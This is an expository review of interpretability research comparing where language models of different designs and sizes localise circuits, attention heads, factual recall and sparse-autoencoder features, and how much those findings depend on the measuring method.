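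Researchers can try to translate a small model's circuit to a larger model instead of copying it. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) scores how important each component of a small model is to a task, then learns how these components correspond to those of a larger model to predict which parts of the larger model matter. Across six tasks and two model families, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour, in some cases better than a circuit found by searching that model directly. The method worked best from Llama-3 1B to Llama-3 3B, and less well across larger differences in size and in Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 models.

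Meta made both Llama models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training them further. Their components may correspond partly because they came from the same model. The weaker results for Qwen are probably a better guide to how well components correspond between models that don't share an origin.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, 2026) compared Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on more demanding tasks, including school mathematics and programming. They switched off random subsets of attention heads, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. The regression assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. This let them find important heads with 100 to 400 tests, whereas switching off each head in Llama 3.1 8B separately takes 1,024.

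Switching off the five most important heads for mathematics reduced accuracy on a set of school problems by 40.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 22.8 in the 1B model. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by only about one point in both. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate abilities in fewer heads. Their Qwen results don't fit this well:

| Model | Loss in mathematics (points) | Loss in programming (points) |
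|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 |

Among the Qwen models, the largest lost the least accuracy in mathematics, and the smallest lost the most in programming. The Llama figures are also hard to interpret, because a model that solves few problems to begin with has less accuracy to lose.

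A model's size can affect what an attention head does as well as how much it matters. In the 1B and 3B Llama models, answering questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity depended on the same one or two heads. Switching off just one of them reduced accuracy to chance, both on these questions and on a general knowledge test in the same multiple-choice format. The heads therefore seem to help the model answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. The researchers found no such heads in the 8B model. Someone who studied only a small model might mistake these heads for the place where hazardous knowledge is stored.

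### Heads that many tasks use

Two studies from 2026 looked for attention heads that serve many tasks at once and found them at different depths, although such heads might seem the most likely to keep the same position across model families.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers of 12 heads, on twelve tasks. The researchers wrote several paraphrases of each prompt and calculated how the model's error would change with each weight. They then looked for heads and MLP matrices where the results agreed across paraphrases, and checked which ones recurred across tasks. The heads used broadly across tasks were in layers 0 to 2 in GPT-2 small, but mainly in layers 9 and 10 in Pythia-160M, which had none in layers 0 to 4.

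The evidence for Pythia is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested each set by keeping only the part of the residual stream associated with it and measuring the model's preference for the right answer. The set from GPT-2 small increased this preference on all twelve tasks. The set from Pythia had a sizeable effect on only two, both about gender, and 22 randomly chosen components did better on those. The classification also depends on the cut-off for broad use. Lowering it by a fifth changed the labels of 36 of the 168 components in GPT-2 small. Pythia may use such heads in its late layers, or the method may have failed to find the right ones.

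The same study found a clearer difference between the two models on the greater-than task, even though they have the same number of layers and heads. GPT-2 small relied mainly on two heads, in layers 9 and 10. Pythia-160M used five heads in layers 5, 7 and 8, plus part of a late MLP that also contributed to subject-verb agreement. A search limited to attention heads would therefore find most of the mechanism in GPT-2 small but miss an important part of it in Pythia-160M.

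Bair and colleagues identified broadly used heads more directly, by switching off one head at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell on several tasks. The table lists these heads by layer and head number, both counted from 0.

| Model | Heads per layer | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 31 | 29, 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 22, 23 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 29, 31 | 29, 31 |
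| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 3 | none |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 40 | 27 | none |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 | none | none |

In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off head 29 of layer 1 lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on general benchmarks. The model began to repeat itself, and on one programming test it returned the same function for every problem. Another of these heads, head 31 of layer 0, attended overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. The model seems to need these heads to work at all, so their stable position is weak evidence about where a concept such as refusal will be.

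The broadly used heads have almost the same layer and head numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The 3B model has fewer heads per layer, so its head numbers differ, but in all three models these heads are the last one or two in their layer. Since head order is arbitrary, this would be a remarkable coincidence if the models had been trained separately. Pruning is a simpler explanation, because the two smaller models could have inherited these heads from the 8B model. If so, the three Llama models count as only one piece of evidence about position. Bair and colleagues describe the broadly used heads as typically among the last in their layer, but this doesn't hold for Qwen, where they are number 3 of 28 in one model and number 27 of 40 in another. In both families, these heads tend to be in the first layer or two.

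GPT-2 small fits that tendency, but Pythia-160M does not. It is unclear whether Pythia is a real exception, because the two studies define broad use differently and nobody has applied Bair and colleagues' test to it.

### Small models and simple tasks

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in wide use. The largest model that Bali and colleagues retrained has 124 million parameters, and Trott's largest has 410 million. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion. Researchers can afford to retrain a model dozens of times only when it is small, so the cleanest experiments use the models least like those in wide use.

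The tasks are simple too. Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that each require a single word or number as the answer, partly because small models can do them. They tested the algorithm's stability in detail only for the indirect-object task. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, in which case two models could differ in method as well as in which heads they use. Bair and colleagues studied harder tasks, but they identified heads that a task needs, not the steps by which a model solves it. When they kept those heads and switched off most of the others, the results were poor.

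Circuits for tasks that combine several steps already differ in some ways between models at a billion parameters. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared these circuits in models of different designs and found that the details did not carry over. If the same is true of models with 70 billion parameters or more, the paper argues, each one will need its own search. It suggests that models of the same class may still share regularities, such as building these circuits on previous-token heads. This is based on a single model, OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. If it holds more widely, researchers would know which type of head to look for first in a similar model, but not which layer or head number to expect.

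## Do language models of different designs store facts in the same layers and learn the same features?

Researchers have repeated causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores one part of the network at a time, on language models of very different designs. They have mostly used it to locate facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Other researchers have compared whether two models have features for the same things, regardless of where those features are. Models with the same features may still form them in different places. For example, one model may form a feature for Seattle a third of the way through its layers and another two thirds of the way through.

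### Facts in GPT models

Meng and colleagues, whose tracing pointed to layer 15 of GPT-2 XL's residual stream, also tested whether MLP or attention layers supply the information there. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name raised the correct answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, with the largest effect from the window centred on layer 17 of 48. Restoring attention outputs at that token raised it by only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its largest effect came from the window centred on layer 32.

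The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recognize the subject and add stored facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. To test this, they restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that the MLPs above them retrieve the facts. Holding the attention outputs in their corrupted state did not have a similar effect.

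Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. MLPs again had a large effect at the subject's last token, but the peak layers differed between models. Attention in the first few layers had a larger effect at that token than it did in GPT-2. They suggested that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two.

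### A model without attention

Mamba is a language model that reads text in order and updates a running summary, called a state, at each token. It has no attention heads or MLPs. Each of its blocks has one path that brings in information from earlier tokens through the state and another, called the gate, that controls how much of the result passes through. An output matrix then adds the gated result to the residual stream.

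Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and in a Pythia transformer of the same size. They corrupted prompts by swapping the subject, so that "Michael Jordan professionally played" became "Pelé professionally played", and measured the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered:

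IE = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Here p is the probability of the original answer, "basketball". An indirect effect (IE) of 1 means that the restoration recovered everything.

The overall pattern matched that in the GPT models. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token had a strong effect in the early and middle layers. Restoring it at the prompt's last token had almost no effect up to layer 46 of 64, then the effect jumped to 1. The shift from the subject's last token to the prompt's last token was more abrupt than in Pythia.

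Mamba's components did not match those of transformers as well. Its state path had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in GPT models. In transformers, MLPs have a strong effect only at the subject's last token, but no component of Mamba showed this pattern. The gate came closest, but its effect was very weak, and the output matrix mattered at both places. Mamba therefore has an equivalent for a finding such as "the model recalls the fact at the end of the subject's name", but not for "the fact is in the MLPs".

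Mamba and Pythia were also similar in how well a simple formula could read out their facts. For each relation, such as a company and its headquarters, Sen Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear formula to five examples and used it to replace the later part of the model's computation. The formulas reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, they worked poorly for relations with many possible answers.

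Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that reading order explains the similarity. A model that reads from left to right can identify "Eiffel Tower" only when it reaches the last token of the name, so it can't usefully look up facts about the tower before then. If they are right, any model that reads in this order should look up facts at the same position in the sentence, but not necessarily in the same layer or component. The evidence so far comes from one Mamba model.

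### Attention and MLPs in Qwen models

Two transformers with the same kinds of component can also differ in how much each component contributes to recalling facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model answered correctly. The DeepSeek models were LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its larger model, R1.

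All three tests were run at the last token of the subject's name. The first restored one component's output in a corrupted run. The second, severing, restored the residual stream but kept the attention or MLP output corrupted, and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared. The table shows the results for four models, with severing figures from the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated.

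| Model | Layers | Strongest restoration effect | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Early MLPs | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | Early MLPs | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | Early attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | Early attention | 0% | 84% |

The first two tests give conflicting results for the Qwen-based models. Restoration points to attention, but severing attention barely reduces the effect, while severing MLPs removes most of it. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention's role, because information can reach its destination by another route. They therefore ran a third test, in which they set the output of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were plausible facts about the subject. Zeroing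 early attention layers substantially reduced this count in the Qwen-based models.

The paper concludes that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention. This is stronger than the evidence supports, because severing the MLPs removed 84% of the effect, which the possibility of other routes for attention doesn't explain. The results are consistent if early attention gathers information that the MLPs then use. The paper's appendix describes the larger set of Qwen models as using both components at the early layers.

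A model's family doesn't reliably predict the result either. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong effect of early attention in the restoration test. In the third test, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, while LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on early MLPs. The DeepSeek models mostly behaved like the LLaMA or Qwen models they came from, which again suggests that further training tends to preserve where facts are stored.

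Choe and colleagues looked for a cause of the difference and did not find one. The difference remained when every subject was a single token, so it does not come from combining the parts of a long name. Depth does not explain it either, because Qwen-2.5-14B has as many layers as GPT-2 XL and still relies on early attention, while some shallow models do not. This counts against Meng and colleagues' explanation for GPT-J. The number of heads, the width of the MLPs, the type of attention and the size of the vocabulary also did not distinguish the two groups. These models differ in training data as well as design, so the study cannot show that architecture is responsible.

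### Which expert holds the fact?

Many recent language models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In these mixture-of-experts models, a layer number alone doesn't identify which experts processed a token.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) traces facts in two of these models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per token. Mixtral-8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two per token. The researchers used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested that choice on another 128. They measured how much a restoration raised the right answer's score relative to a wrong answer's.

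In Qwen3, layer 44 had the largest effect. Restoring all the experts' combined output there raised the score by 0.90. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than the other active experts did on average. In Mixtral, the search selected layer 19, with an effect of 0.46, though layer 21 had a slightly larger effect on the test facts. Restoring the chosen expert alone raised the score by only 0.10, less than other active experts did on average. Restoring the pair of experts that the router had selected raised the score more than restoring random pairs, so the effect came from the pair rather than from one expert.

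Lu and colleagues restored activations at the last token of the prompt, while the layer 17 result in GPT-2 XL came from restoring them at the end of the subject's name, so the layers are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues' layers correspond to the later stage, where Meng and colleagues found attention more important. The relative depths also differ widely between the two mixture-of-experts models, at 0.92 and 0.59, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the number of experts.

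### How to match the features of two models

Comparing content starts with a sparse autoencoder for each model, which gives two long lists of features in unrelated orders. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched such lists in four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how active every feature is on every token.
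2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose five strongest tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features share one partner.
4. Compare how the remaining features' vectors are arranged in the two models.

Suppose each model has one feature for weekdays, one for months and one for anger. The second step pairs each feature with its counterpart in the other model. The fourth step checks whether "weekdays" is closer to "months" than to "anger" in both models. Because the two models have different coordinates, this step doesn't compare vectors from one model directly with vectors from the other.

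Lan and colleagues used two scores for the fourth step. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the linear combinations of each model's coordinates that agree most closely, so it tolerates stretching as well as rotation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between all pairs of features in each model and correlates the two sets of distances. RSA is stricter because stretching a space changes its distances.

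The matched features in layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Their RSA similarity was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score is lower because the distances among the matched features agree only weakly, even though the features span similar spaces.

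Typically about 20% of the pairs passed the filters, with a range of roughly 10% to 30%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers kept only 7%, and SVCCA was 0.3. These percentages don't estimate how many concepts the models share, because having one keyword in common is a weak requirement and the shuffled baseline applies only to the similarity scores, not to the share of pairs that pass the filters. A feature may also lack a match because of the autoencoders, since two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features.

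Some groups of concepts matched better than others. In two Pythia models, 32 features for countries had an SVCCA score of 0.72, compared with 0.14 for shuffled pairs. In Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 country features scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores for small groups need their own baseline. In the Pythia comparison, shuffled pairs scored 0.05 for 228 features about time but 0.15 for 24 features about emotions.

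Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to test whether features match across a fourfold difference in size. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, compared with 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairs. The highest RSA score was only about 0.22. Lan and colleagues had already compared these two models, so the study mainly confirms their result.

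A probe or steering vector built on the 2B model doesn't fit the 9B model, because the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in the first and 3,584 in the second. The two models agree only after SVCCA picks suitable linear combinations, and a tool would need a comparable translation. Son and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that developers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model.

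### The same features at different depths

These comparisons also show which layers match, and the numbers are rarely the same:

| Models | Layers in each | Well-matched layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m (Lan and colleagues) | 6 and 12 | 2–3 and 4–7 | 0.33–0.50 and 0.33–0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (Lan and colleagues) | 26 and 42 | 11 and 21 | 0.42 and 0.50 |
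| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (Son and colleagues) | 26 and 42 | 14 and 19 | 0.54 and 0.45 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B (Lan and colleagues) | 18 and 26 | 12 and 14 | 0.67 and 0.54 |

Middle layers in one model tend to match middle layers in another, so relative depth is a better guide than the layer number, though a rough one. The second and third rows compare the same two models, but the larger model's layer is relatively deeper in the second row and relatively shallower in the third. Son and colleagues found scores between 0.64 and 0.71 across a block of middle layers, so the highest score does not identify one correct pair.

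A feature can also remain in the residual stream for many layers after a model computes it, so a high similarity score between layers of two models shows that both layers carry similar features, but not that both models compute them there. Mamba and Pythia recall facts at the same point in a sentence, but their features for those facts may still differ, so researchers have to test location and content separately.

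### One dictionary for several models

Matching two finished dictionaries leaves most features without an accepted partner. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE: One Feature Dictionary Across Language Models*, instead trained a single dictionary on four language models at once: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with about a billion parameters. (Lei and Yao's dictionary for SD-XL has the same name but is a different system.)

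Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations. The four models share only the list of features. Because they divide text into tokens differently, the researchers matched stretches of tokens that decode to the same words. During training, either all four encoders together or the encoder of one randomly selected model usually determines which features are active for all four. Training also requires each model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations.

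The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained on each model separately. When each encoder independently selected its 128 strongest features for a piece of text, all four models shared an average of 59. The strengths of a shared feature in different models correlated 1.8 times as highly as those of features that were trained separately and then matched.

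This shows that one list of features can describe four models well, but it is weaker evidence that the models would have produced the same list independently, because the training objective rewards agreement. A better test is to freeze the list, then add a new model and train only its encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a form of attention that takes less computation. The old features explained 97% as much of the new model's variation as a list made for it alone.

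The automatic labelling method found a clear label for only about 17% of the features, but those labels also transferred fairly well, scoring 0.85 out of 1 for clarity when tested across all four models. Scores for how strongly a feature affects a model's output matched less well, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models. Two models can therefore share a feature for the same concept but use it differently.

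The researchers decided in advance to read every model about 85% of the way through its layers. When they used the same method at mid-depth, they got different results for reconstructing one model from another. So even with a shared dictionary, researchers still have to choose where to read each model.

### Crosscoders and their preference for shared features

A crosscoder asks a slightly different question, namely which features two models share and which belong to only one. It uses a single set of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on for both models, but gives each feature two vectors:

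activation in A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

activation in B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

If feature 1 matters only to model A, its vector for model B, b₁, should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of a feature's two vectors, using R = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖). If the lengths are equal, R is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If a has length 3 and b has length 1, R is 0.75. A feature that belongs only to A would have an R of 1.

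Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features because training minimizes the two models' errors together. If a crosscoder has room for one more feature, a concept that both models have might reduce each model's error by 1, for a total of 2. A concept found only in model A would have to reduce A's error by more than 2 to be chosen instead. The crosscoder can therefore miss the differences that someone checking a new model wants to find.

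In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reduced this bias by dividing the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one shared by both. A feature in model A's part cannot contribute to reconstructing model B, so it no longer has to compete on how much it reduces the two models' combined error.

The new crosscoder was tested on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model, and others matched no concept.

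The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers and reserving 5% of the features for individual models. They found several Qwen features related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening these features changed the models' answers as expected. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment. In a second comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

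A feature in the reserved part may still represent a concept that the other model has, because the researchers impose the division. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear translation between the models and used it to steer the second model with the first one's feature. Another language model judged whether the effects were similar. The effects differed more often for features from the reserved parts than for the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder, which suggests that the reserved features are more specific to one model. The researchers chose the 5% share, so it doesn't measure how much the two models differ.

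### Mixture-of-experts and ordinary models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary ("dense") model on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Using the same data removes one of the usual confounding factors. Both models used the same number of parameters per token. The researchers used a crosscoder to compare the outputs of the two models' third layers.

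The relative length of each feature's vectors in the two models indicated that 18,940 features (82%) were shared, 3,226 belonged to the dense model and 910 to the mixture-of-experts model. But many of the shared features had vectors pointing in unrelated directions in the two models, and some had vectors pointing in opposite directions. Chaudhari and colleagues found the same mismatch with an ordinary crosscoder and concluded that this type of crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

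Unrelated directions are weak evidence for that conclusion, since separately trained models can use different coordinates. Exactly opposite vectors are harder to explain this way. Comparing vector lengths can show that both models use a dictionary entry, but not that the entry means the same thing in both. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the features mean, and they call for that as a next step.

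They also had to adjust the procedure. To help separate the two kinds of feature, their crosscoder sets aside some features as shared and penalizes their activity less. Earlier comparisons of a model with its own fine-tuned copy set this penalty at 10–20% of the usual one. For two models trained from scratch, that setting gave poor reconstructions and about 70% worked better, so a procedure that transfers to a new pair of models may still need new settings.

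### Do all models converge on one representation?

Huh and colleagues (2024) made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that neural networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text.

One of their main measures compares each item's nearest neighbours in two models. They gave 1,024 pictures to an image model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then listed the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. If a picture of a beach and its caption have three neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.3. The average score, which would be about 0.01 by chance, tended to be higher for language models that predict text better.

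*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned, the first being their width. On measures such as CKA, unrelated sets of activations have some similarity by chance, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. A model four times as wide therefore has about four times the chance similarity on the same inputs. The neighbour score mostly avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs.

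The second reason is that deeper models have more opportunities for a high score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. This practice also means that the hypothesis doesn't predict which layers will match. A perfect match between layer 5 of one model and layer 40 of another would support it as strongly as a match at equal depth.

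Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing between the two models' inputs many times, repeating the comparison each time, and counting only similarity above what shuffling produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge only on which items are near each other.

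It is not yet clear how to interpret this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the neighbour measures and the measures of overall geometry differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of similarity criteria they meet.

Agreement about neighbours may also be coarser than it looks. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of images and text with up to a million items and found that the trend weakened as the collection grew. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a terrier may be the few other dogs. In a large one, two models agree only if they rank the same dogs, out of thousands, as most similar. The overlap in the large collection was only about 1%, though still well above chance.

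*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers before they settle on an answer and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were, so a good part of the similarity must come from the shared transformer design. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same concepts, let alone that they use them in the same way.

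*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations in different models. The representations may be similar because of spurious correlations in the models' data. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

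## How much of the disagreement comes from the measuring method?

Suppose causal tracing points to layer 12 in one language model and to layer 20 in another. It is tempting to conclude that the two models store the fact in different places. But Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, got both answers from a single model. They traced one fact in GPT-2 XL, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed only the wording of the prompt:

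| Prompt | Layer picked by tracing |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, two wordings of the question gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often rewording changes the layer, and an average over many facts should be steadier. But an eight-layer gap between two models means little if rewording the question can produce the same gap in one of them. Repeating a method on an unchanged model is the only way to know how much its results vary on their own. Lei and Yao did this in SD-XL and found that changing only the starting noise replaced about three of a concept's top ten features.

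### Two dictionaries for one model

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights too, so training them on one model can produce many different dictionaries of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features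 per dictionary, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no partner in the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well (0.87 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the second dictionary was active on fragments of longer words. A researcher who had only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model has no feature for these citations.

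The comparisons between language models in the previous section have the same problem. But Lan and colleagues used a different matching rule, so their figure of about 20% can't be compared directly with these.

The autoencoder's settings also affect the result. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more features active at once, and more overlap after longer training. ReLU autoencoders, which are trained with a penalty on feature strengths, agreed better than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each token. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two types in GPT-2 at similar sparsity. They found that 81% of ReLU features recurred in nearly every run, compared with 52% of TopK features, but the ReLU dictionary explained less of the variation in the activations (83%, compared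 with 89%).

Agreement can also be an artefact of the measuring method. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, from the same random seed. Another group had used this collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depended on the shared seed.

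### More data and closer neighbours

An obvious remedy is to train on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the smallest amounts gave reconstructions close to the reference's. The features took much longer to settle, as these results for Gemma-2-2B show:

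| Training tokens | Shared with the reference (BatchTopK) | Shared with the reference (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active features across a batch of tokens. More data makes features more reproducible, but a dictionary can work well long before its individual features are reproducible.

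Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary (apart from the order of its entries) and training finds it. Those conditions may not hold in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of the features still appeared in almost no other run.

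The match rate depends on the similarity cut-off. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of two features with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one responding to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Pairs like this could count as matches under McCann's cut-off of 0.5, which gave a 98% match between models.

Some features are more likely than others to recur across runs, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict which ones from a single dictionary. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In Pythia-70m, crowded features recurred more often, and crowding alone separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature is active. They had expected isolated features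 to be the stable ones, because they thought every run would have to find them, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices.

Lim and colleagues tested whether features in crowded regions have matches simply because another feature is always nearby. They randomly rotated the second dictionary, which keeps its crowded regions but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7, and crowding had no predictive power. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. However, all the runs used the same data order, which probably made matches easier to find.

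Lim and colleagues combined crowding with five other simple statistics in a classifier, which they trained on Pythia-70m. It also worked on Pythia-410m (AUROC 0.82) and, after they rescaled the statistics to fit GPT-2, on GPT-2 small (0.77). Without the rescaling, it scored 0.41 on GPT-2 small, which is worse than guessing. Someone planning to look for features in another model could use such a classifier to leave out those that would probably not recur even in the same model.

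### Two pairs of axes for one plane

A feature that fails to recur may still belong to a region that does. Suppose that some of a model's activations lie in a plane, and that one dictionary describes the plane with the vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). A second dictionary uses b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), the same axes turned by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct the activation (1, 3):

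(1, 3) = 1·a₁ + 3·a₂

(1, 3) ≈ 2.82·b₁ + 1.41·b₂

If most activations lie along a₁ or a₂, sparsity favours the first dictionary, because one feature is usually enough to represent each activation. If they point in all directions, neither dictionary is better, and the random seed determines which one training finds. The features then have different directions and probably different labels, although the two dictionaries span the same plane.

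In this example each b vector has a similarity of 0.71 with its nearest a vector, so it barely passes the usual cut-off of 0.7. With three axes, a vector equally close to all of them has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so researchers would count it as missing.

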